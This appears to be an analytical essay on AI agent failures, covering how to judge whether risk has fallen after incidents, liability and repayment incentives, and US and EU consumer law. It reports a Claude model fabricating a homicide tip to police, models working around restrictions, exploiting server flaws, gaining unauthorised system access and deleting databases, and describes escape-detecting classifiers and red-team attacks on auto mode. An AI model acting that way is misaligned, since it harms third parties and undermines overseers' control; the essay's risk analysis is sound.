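Few studies have directly tested repayment with AI agents. An experiment could separate the effect of having been repaid from the effect of expecting repayment. Participants would use an agent that fails once and causes a loss, and the experimenter would refund a random half of them. Within both the refunded and unrefunded groups, the experimenter would tell a random half that they would bear any later loss and promise the other half a refund.

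| | Must bear the next loss | Will get a refund for the next loss |
|---|---|---|
| No refund for the first loss | Full signal, full incentive | Full signal, weaker incentive |
| Refund for the first loss | Possibly weaker signal, full incentive | Possibly weaker signal, weaker incentive |

The left-hand column, where participants know that they would bear the next loss, would show whether a refund hides the risk. If participants who had been refunded checked less and estimated a lower failure rate than those who had not, they had learned less from the failure. Moral hazard would show up as a difference between the columns, with participants estimating the same failure rate but checking less when they expected a refund.

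The experimenter would also need to measure how harmful participants expect a failure to be, since Dillon's account suggests that a rescue may change that belief without changing how often they expect failures. Participants should lose some unpaid time as well as money when the agent fails. Otherwise a refund would cover their whole loss, and the experiment would overstate how much repayment reduces the care people take outside the laboratory.

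## How to check that the risk has fallen as well as the alarm

The return of users after an incident is poor evidence that the agent has become safer. To judge whether they are right to return, a safety lead or regulator has to examine the agent and the company that runs it. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Did the company find the cause of the failure, and does the repair remove it?
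2. Has the failure rate fallen?
3. Has the largest possible loss shrunk?
4. Could the company repay a loss that hit many users at once?

### Whether the repair removes the cause

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the website gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

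Prohibiting that too would probably leave much of the problem in place. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, which also include exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a fee or token to reach data. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A rule about forms wouldn't stop a model from evading a fee. The agent at PocketOS also looked for a workaround when its credential didn't work.

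Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a repeat there but doesn't protect customers whose agents need the web. It is also changing its training, which could reduce the tendency itself but is harder for outsiders to verify. Its new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Replaying known cases is a sensible test, but tools can pass it by recognising those cases and still miss others. It would be more convincing if they also blocked cases their builders had never seen.

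A repair can be good enough even if it leaves the cause in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model's attempt to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a human. The model may still be as inclined to escape, but the risk is lower if the block is reliable. The judge should ask whether the block covers every route to the same damage. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions didn't help PocketOS because it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

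### How many clean tasks are enough

After a repair, a company may point out that nothing has gone wrong since. How much this shows depends on the number of tasks. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

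If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 300 takes about 900 tasks without a failure.

The rule of three is stricter than the updating formula. In the earlier example, the first user could stop checking after 233 clean tasks, when her estimated failure rate fell below 0.375%. Under the rule of three, she would need 800 clean tasks, because the rule excludes her earlier record and uses a cautious upper bound instead of a best estimate. It suits someone who doubts that the old record applies to a repaired agent.

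A good agent can fail the test. An agent that fails in 1 task out of 600, half the 1-in-300 rate being tested, has a 22% chance of completing 900 tasks without a failure. A single failure therefore doesn't show that the repair was useless, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks, so the judge would need about 1,420 tasks instead of 900.

The tasks also have to include the kind of situation that caused the original failure. If 1 task in 50 involves a credential error, 900 tasks without a failure include only about 18 such errors, and the agent could still be mishandling 15% of them. Staging several hundred credential errors in a test environment would be quicker and more informative. Undetected failures also weaken the evidence. If checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the judge needs 1,800 tasks with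 no detected failure.

Few users can do this alone. Someone who delegates ten tasks a day would need 90 days to reach 900 tasks, and the vendor might release a new version before then. The vendor can pool all its users' tasks and may reach 900 within minutes.

### How much one failure could destroy

A lower failure rate is little help if each failure can do more damage. Suppose a repair cuts the failure rate from 0.66% to 0.13%, and a reassured user then connects the agent to an account where a failure would cost $50,000 instead of $5,000. The expected loss per task roughly doubles, from $33 to $65. This could happen in practice, since Lemkin gave Replit's agent far more to do after it deleted his database.

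Someone checking whether the risk has fallen can estimate the largest possible loss without waiting for another failure, by listing everything the agent's permissions allow it to do. Narrower permissions reduce that loss only if the system enforces them. Backups reduce it only if the agent's credentials can't delete them and somebody has recently confirmed that they can be restored. A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, because an agent limited to $500 per payment can still lose $100,000 in 200 payments.

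None of this helps once an agent has published a private document or sent a false accusation. The user can reduce such losses only beforehand, by denying the agent access to private documents or reviewing its messages before it sends them.

### Whether the company could repay everyone

Thousands of users may run the same model and receive the same update, so they can all suffer the same failure at once. Suppose a vendor promises to cover the losses of 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $5,000. If their losses are independent, the vendor will pay about $5 million a year, and a fund of $6 million will almost always be enough.

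But each customer's 1% risk could instead come from a 5% chance per year of a faulty update that hits a fifth of all customers. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the vendor pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year with a faulty update. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without such an update. The fund would look more than adequate during that time, but would cover only 6% of the loss when a faulty update came.

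A fund's balance has the same weakness as an exchange's proof of reserves, which shows what the company holds but not what it might owe. Anyone judging whether the risk has fallen also needs to know how many users one fault could affect.

### Why known incidents are a poor count

Counting incidents before and after the repair can mislead because incidents can go unnoticed, as the false tip in Philadelphia did at first. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and published its report two days later.

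The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) notes that it can correctly be counted as 81 days from the tip or nine days from the tip's discovery. The 72 days before discovery matter more for judging risk, because they show how long a failure can stay hidden even when the company has a full record of what its model did. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police had no reason to look for it. A customer who keeps no logs might never discover such a failure, and users expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

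The number of known incidents also depends on how hard someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

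The count thus rose from three to four without any new failure. The apparent rate fell from one incident per 47,000 transcripts to one per 120 million, because the model probably had no opportunity for such a failure in most of the added transcripts. The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time.

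Rijo points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which these behaviours occurred. Anthropic is still conducting its review and plans to report more cases, so the number of reported cases may rise again even if the models improve. A company that never searches its logs will appear to have a better record.

News coverage can't replace a measured failure rate. Fortune and CBS News both put the murder tip in their headlines, although it had minimal impact and Anthropic considers it much less severe than the earlier security incidents. A story about police and an unsolved murder attracts more attention than one about a model misusing a URL shortener.

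The incident databases rely on media reports and miss many incidents. When Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in one database, 16 in the other and only six in both. If the databases had collected their cases independently, this overlap would suggest about 53 such incidents in total (20 × 16 / 6), including 23 that were in neither. The true number is probably higher, because both databases are likely to pick up the same widely reported cases and would miss failures that no journalist heard about.

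### Waymo's freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the opposite problem, because its incidents cause alarm even though its overall record is good. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

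This is the company's own analysis, and Loupia warns that the result depends on the method. But an independent study of about 50 million miles also found far fewer crashes, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, which the DMV called "an imminent hazard to public safety". Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California.

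The DMV's finding and Waymo's 82% can both be right. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they were near misses, and ten times as many of them would not have changed a count of injury crashes. The 82% also covers driving only up to June.

An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one type of road. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, so freeways probably accounted for a small share of its miles. The following numbers are invented to show what could happen:

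| | Miles | Injury crashes with human drivers | Injury crashes with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95 million | 380 | 66 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 5 | 10 |
| All roads | 100 million | 385 | 76 |

Here the driverless cars have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but twice as many on freeways. By the rule of three, they would need to drive three million freeway miles without an injury crash to show that they were no worse than people there. An agent with an excellent average could also be dangerous at one kind of task, such as changing a live database.

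The DMV's restriction matched the evidence fairly well, since it stopped the kind of driving that had gone wrong and left city rides alone. But it removes the danger only while it is in force. Potter reports that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems. Unless the two halts had different causes, this suggests that the first repair was incomplete.

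Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). If those specialists can take over, the test results should include each takeover that prevented a failure. Otherwise, a lack of failures might only be due to the specialists' alertness.

We could learn little about any of this from ridership. A fall after the order would be hard to interpret, because even passengers who trusted the cars couldn't book freeway rides. Passengers who kept taking city rides may have been right to do so, since the cars' entering construction zones on freeways is weak evidence about how they drive in cities.

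### Figures an operator would have to publish

Outsiders could answer the four questions about an agent if its operator published these figures for each version and each kind of task:

- the number of tasks, and the number of failures at each level of harm;
- how each serious failure came to light, and what share of deliberately planted failures the operator's monitoring caught;
- the dates when each serious failure happened, when somebody found it and when the operator told the people affected;
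- how often the original failure recurred when the operator restaged it, before and after the repair, and in how many attempts;
- the largest loss that one task could cause under the default permissions, the share of users with broader permissions, and the result of the latest test of the backups;
- the largest number of users that one fault could affect, the cost of repaying them all, and the money available to do it.

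## Who should pay for agent failures so that someone keeps checking

A company has more reason to measure and prevent its agent's failures if it has to pay for them. But the more of its users' losses it repays, the less reason they have to check the agent's work.

### How repayment changes the value of a check

In the earlier example of the $25 task, the first user puts the failure rate at 2 in 301 after one failure, so a $5,000 loss costs her an average of $33.22 a task. A $15 check that catches 80% of failures saves her $26.58, so she gains $11.58 by making it. If somebody repays a share r of every loss, the check saves her only (1 − r) × $26.58, but it still costs $15. She gains from checking only if

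(1 − r) × 26.58 > 15, so r < 0.436

Once she expects to get back more than about 44% of a loss, the check no longer pays for itself.

| Share repaid | User's gain, unchecked | User's gain, checked | Her better choice | Cost to the payer | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$8.22 | $3.36 | Check | $0 | $3.36 |
| 40% | $5.07 | $6.01 | Check | $2.66 | $3.36 |
| 50% | $8.39 | $6.68 | Don't check | $16.61 | −$8.22 |
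| 80% | $18.36 | $8.67 | Don't check | $26.58 | −$8.22 |
| 100% | $25.00 | $10.00 | Don't check | $33.22 | −$8.22 |

At 80% repayment, the user earns $18.36 on each unchecked task and the payer loses $26.58, so together they lose $8.22. Raising repayment from 40% to 50% makes the payer's cost six times as high, mostly because the user stops checking.

She would earn the same $18.36 without repayment if narrower permissions capped each loss at $1,000, as in the earlier example. But narrower permissions eliminate four-fifths of the loss, whereas repayment passes that share to someone else.

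The 44% threshold depends on what the check costs. If a precaution prevented the same losses for 50 cents a task, the user would gain from it until repayment reached 98%. As repayment rises, it should therefore discourage slow, expensive checks long before cheap precautions.

### When the vendor can prevent failures more cheaply

Full repayment looks worst in the table because the table assumes that only the user can prevent failures. If the vendor had a 50-cent automatic check that also caught 80% of failures, a vendor that repays everything would save $26.58 a task by running it, and the combined result would rise to $17.86. The user's $15 check would then prevent only another $5.32 of losses, so she would be right to stop checking. A vendor that repays nothing would gain from the automatic check only if it attracted or kept customers.

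The best rule depends on who can prevent the failure more cheaply, and sometimes both sides should take care. Steven Shavell analysed this problem for accidents in general in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under strict liability, the party that causes an accident pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. If only the vendor can reduce the risk, either rule gives it reason to take the right amount of care. If the user can help too, strict liability alone fails because she is fully compensated whatever she does. Negligence can work because a careful vendor owes nothing, which leaves the user to bear the remaining losses.

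Strict liability can also work if the vendor has to repay only users who checked. Suppose it covers every loss in full for users who made the $15 check and nothing for those who didn't. A user then earns $10 a task if she checks and loses $8.22 if she doesn't, so she checks. The vendor pays $6.64 a task for the failures she misses, which leaves the two of them with a combined gain of $3.36. Full repayment removes the reason to check only if users get it whether or not they checked.

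Someone must then decide how much care the user should have taken and whether they took it. If a court required the $15 check even when the vendor's 50-cent check was running, the requirement would waste money.

Shavell also considered how much people engage in a risky activity, which here means how many tasks users delegate. Even with the automatic check, the average loss is $6.64 a task. A user repaid in full for losses would still delegate a task worth only $2 to her. Adding $6.64 to the price of each task could discourage this, but a flat monthly fee would not. Under negligence, a careful vendor doesn't pay for the remaining losses, so it has no reason to limit how much its agents do.

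Some losses remain even when everyone takes due care, and the law has traditionally made one side bear them in full. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) make a case for dividing these losses.

Agent failures usually involve more than two parties. At PocketOS, the user, the maker of the coding tool, the maker of the model and the hosting company could each have prevented the deletion or made it less harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to failures involving several parties, and warns that any party with nothing to lose will invest too little in prevention. It argues that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error may owe nothing.

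### Deductibles, conditions and insurance

With a deductible, the user pays the first part of each loss. To keep the user in the example checking, the deductible would have to exceed $2,822, because below that, checking would cost her more than it saves. A deductible of about $100, like the excess in the UK refund rule, would make almost no difference. But if the deductible were large enough to keep users checking, those who checked and had a loss anyway would also have to pay it.

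A cap on what the vendor owes leaves users with a strong reason to guard against the largest losses, but it also gives the vendor the least reason to prevent them. With a $5,000 cap, the vendor pays all of a $5,000 loss but only a tenth of a $50,000 one.

Making repayment conditional on backups or narrow permissions is more promising, because the payer can often verify these from settings and logs. It is much harder to verify that a user who clicked "approve" had read the command. Compliance could still be disputed. If a guarantee had required narrow access tokens, PocketOS's repayment would have depended on whether customers could create them, which Crane and Railway disagreed about. The payer would also need to specify where backups must be kept, since Railway's off-site copies were the ones that saved the data.

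Insurers can encourage users to check an agent's work by charging less to those who do, if they can tell who checks. The user would then pay at least $6.64 a task if she checked and $33.22 if she didn't, a saving larger than the cost of the check. If everyone pays the same premium, she doesn't have this incentive to check. To price the risk accurately, insurers need failure counts for each kind of task and each version of the agent, which few vendors publish. One faulty update could also cause thousands of claims at once.

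Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Others sell specialist cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI performs worse than expected. This cover encourages measurement, because someone has to establish how well the system performed at the start. But it may not pay for a failure if the agent has always failed at the same rate.

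Mandatory incident reports could provide some of the missing data. But if the deadline for reporting a failure runs from the day a company discovers it, companies have little reason to look for failures, and liability discourages them from doing so. To reduce this problem, regulators could penalise late discovery as well as late reporting, or require companies to search a sample of their logs.

### Automatic checks, and who checks the vendor

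Vendors have begun to replace users' approval with automatic checks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding ordinary approval prompts to the classifier would have helped very little. If a careful $15 check catches 80% of whatever the classifier misses, it is worth making only while the classifier stops less than about 44% of losses. The threshold for repayment is the same, but here the user is right to stop checking above that threshold, because the losses have actually fallen.

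Nobody has shown that the classifier stops 44% of users' losses. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment, so it may not stop an agent from sending a customer the wrong price. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had often chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

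Anthropic no longer charges subscribers for running the classifier, but its terms leave users with most of the loss if the classifier fails. Its commercial incentives are therefore mixed. Customers may leave if the classifier fails to stop a deletion, but also if it blocks too many actions needlessly.

Outside testers can help counter this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with planted dangerous actions and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks to learn from. It then tested the improved version on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. However, this was a two-week pilot with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic published the results itself.

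Audits may soon become more common. Reuters reported in December that six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should look for. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for reviewing its classifier without measuring how many failures the classifier misses. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

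### What US customers can recover

When an agent buys the wrong thing, its user cannot be sure of getting the money back under American law. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. The main federal rules are Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z, which covers credit cards. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, both limit what consumers owe for unauthorised payments and require financial institutions to deal with reported errors. The user's protection therefore depends largely on whether a purchase that the agent got wrong counts as authorised.

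Under Regulation E, an agent's mistaken purchase probably counts as authorised. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Because the customer gave the agent access, the usual right to dispute an unauthorised payment may not apply.

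Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns banks that they could bear such losses anyway, because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. This reading seems harder to defend when the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested.

The rules for credit cards are more open to dispute. Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) leaves the question of authority to state or other law. Customers can also dispute a purchase because the item was not as described. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) says that the merchant then bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched its listing and the customer's instructions. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has a reason to emphasise their exposure. If it is right, the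 loss can fall on a business that could do almost nothing to stop the agent from misreading a request.

How an agent pays can matter more than the mistake it makes. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent may pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, through a system with no right to reverse a payment, which would leave the customer with none of the protections that come with a card. If a user lets the agent choose how to pay, that choice may determine whether she can get a refund.

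### What card companies promise

Card companies are writing their own rules for agents. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholders had made the payment. The rules also require agents to buy only within the cardholder's criteria, but they include no special procedure for disputing a purchase that doesn't meet those criteria. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, which gives providers some reason to be careful even if they owe the customer nothing. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them earlier in the year.

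In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to protect eligible US cardholders from charges and other reasonable costs caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a record of what the cardholder approved, and the cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says American Express is the only credit card provider "currently" offering such protection, but the company's page says it will apply "in the future".

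Claims under American Express's promise may fail if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" product, so customers have a reason to say exactly what they want. But this condition could also exclude the purchases where the agent had the most discretion and the customer most needed protection. Because American Express makes the promise, rather than the agent's vendor, the vendor would have a strong reason to prevent errors only if American Express recovered the money from it or threatened to end its registration.

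OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the items, total and selected card before each purchase, and the user approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Cards keep their existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that the wallet began reaching ChatGPT Plus subscribers in December, after launching first for Pro subscribers.

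This screen is probably a better check than a prompt about a single computer command, because shoppers can compare the items with what they wanted. But it also creates evidence that they agreed to the purchase. If people start approving these screens as automatically as other prompts, they will lose their best argument for a refund without catching more mistakes. Chargeflow adds that, under the wallet's terms, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it.

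Banks can also limit their exposure by refusing payments made by agents. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. This prevents the loss, but it also stops customers from delegating purchases that way.

### What vendors exclude, and what EU law adds

Outside card payments, users mostly depend on the vendor's terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide its consumer services "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap other liability at the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' fees. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, or about 5% of a $5,000 loss, and perhaps nothing if the loss was deleted data.

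Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all "Actions" that its services take for them, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* records a cap like OpenAI's. In a comparison, Loyal Agents found that xAI, the maker of Grok, also puts the risk on consumers. Loyal Agents also notes that companies building agents on these models can still accept duties that the model makers exclude. Businesses often have separate contracts, and all these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

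If the vendor in the example repaid 5% of a loss, the user would still have almost all of her reason to check, but the vendor would have hardly any direct reason to prevent the loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will change this for some losses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and they can't exclude that liability in their terms. Courts can reduce compensation if the victim was also at fault. This combination resembles the rule in Shavell's analysis that gives both sides a reason to take care.

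But the directive covers only people, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. A family whose agent deleted its photographs might have a claim if it could show the agent was defective. PocketOS would not, because it is a company and lost business data. Someone whose agent merely bought an overpriced filter would not have a claim either.

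According to Chargeflow, a separate EU proposal, the draft Digital Fairness Act of November 2026, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract an agent makes, only those within set limits, or none. It would not settle who pays for a bad purchase.

### Arguments for user, vendor and shared liability

Visa's rule and the vendors' terms put most of the responsibility on users. The best argument for this is that users know how much a mistake would harm them and choose which tasks and permissions to give the agent. This is persuasive when the user is a software company that connects an agent to a live database, but less so when the user is a shopper, who cannot see how often the agent fails and has no practical way to make it more reliable.

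Supporters of vendor liability argue that vendors can measure failures across all their users and fix them for everyone. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Catherine Sharkey and Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero among the legal scholars who argue that developers may be liable for defective design. Some of this work also suggests that courts could make companies give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. Both approaches aim to make safer design more profitable. But vendors would pass some of the cost on to customers, and careful users would pay for careless ones unless prices or repayments depended on the precautions each user took.

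*Delegation Rights* (2026), one of several proposals for dividing responsibility, would make the provider responsible when its agent goes beyond its task, the platform responsible for negligent basic security, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. High-risk providers might also need insurance or a bond. Under this proposal, Crane would probably bear little of the PocketOS loss, since nobody has reported that he overrode a warning. Cursor and Railway would still have to settle their shares.

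*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes judging developers by whether their products include specific safeguards, such as confirmation steps and logs that show when an agent strayed from its task. Under its proposal, courts could assign more fault to users who knowingly switched to an autonomous mode. That seems fair if the users understood the risk, but it is hard to apply when the vendor makes autonomy the default, because users who never opened the settings have hardly chosen it.

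A third approach is to repay users first and manage the risk financially. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes an agent that loses $10,000 on an unauthorised bet, and writes that nobody currently has to repay it. Lichtenberg reports that researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organisations have proposed an "Agentic Risk Standard" modelled on escrow and insurance. The standard would make repayment more dependable, but whether anyone kept checking would depend on how well the price of cover reflected each agent's and user's risk.

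A shared rule that splits every loss evenly can leave nobody checking. Suppose the user's check costs $15 and the vendor's costs $14 instead of 50 cents. Either check would prevent $26.58 of losses, but the party making it would save only half of that, $13.29. Since that is less than either check costs, neither party would check. Dividing responsibility by duty avoids this because a party that neglects its duty bears the whole resulting loss.
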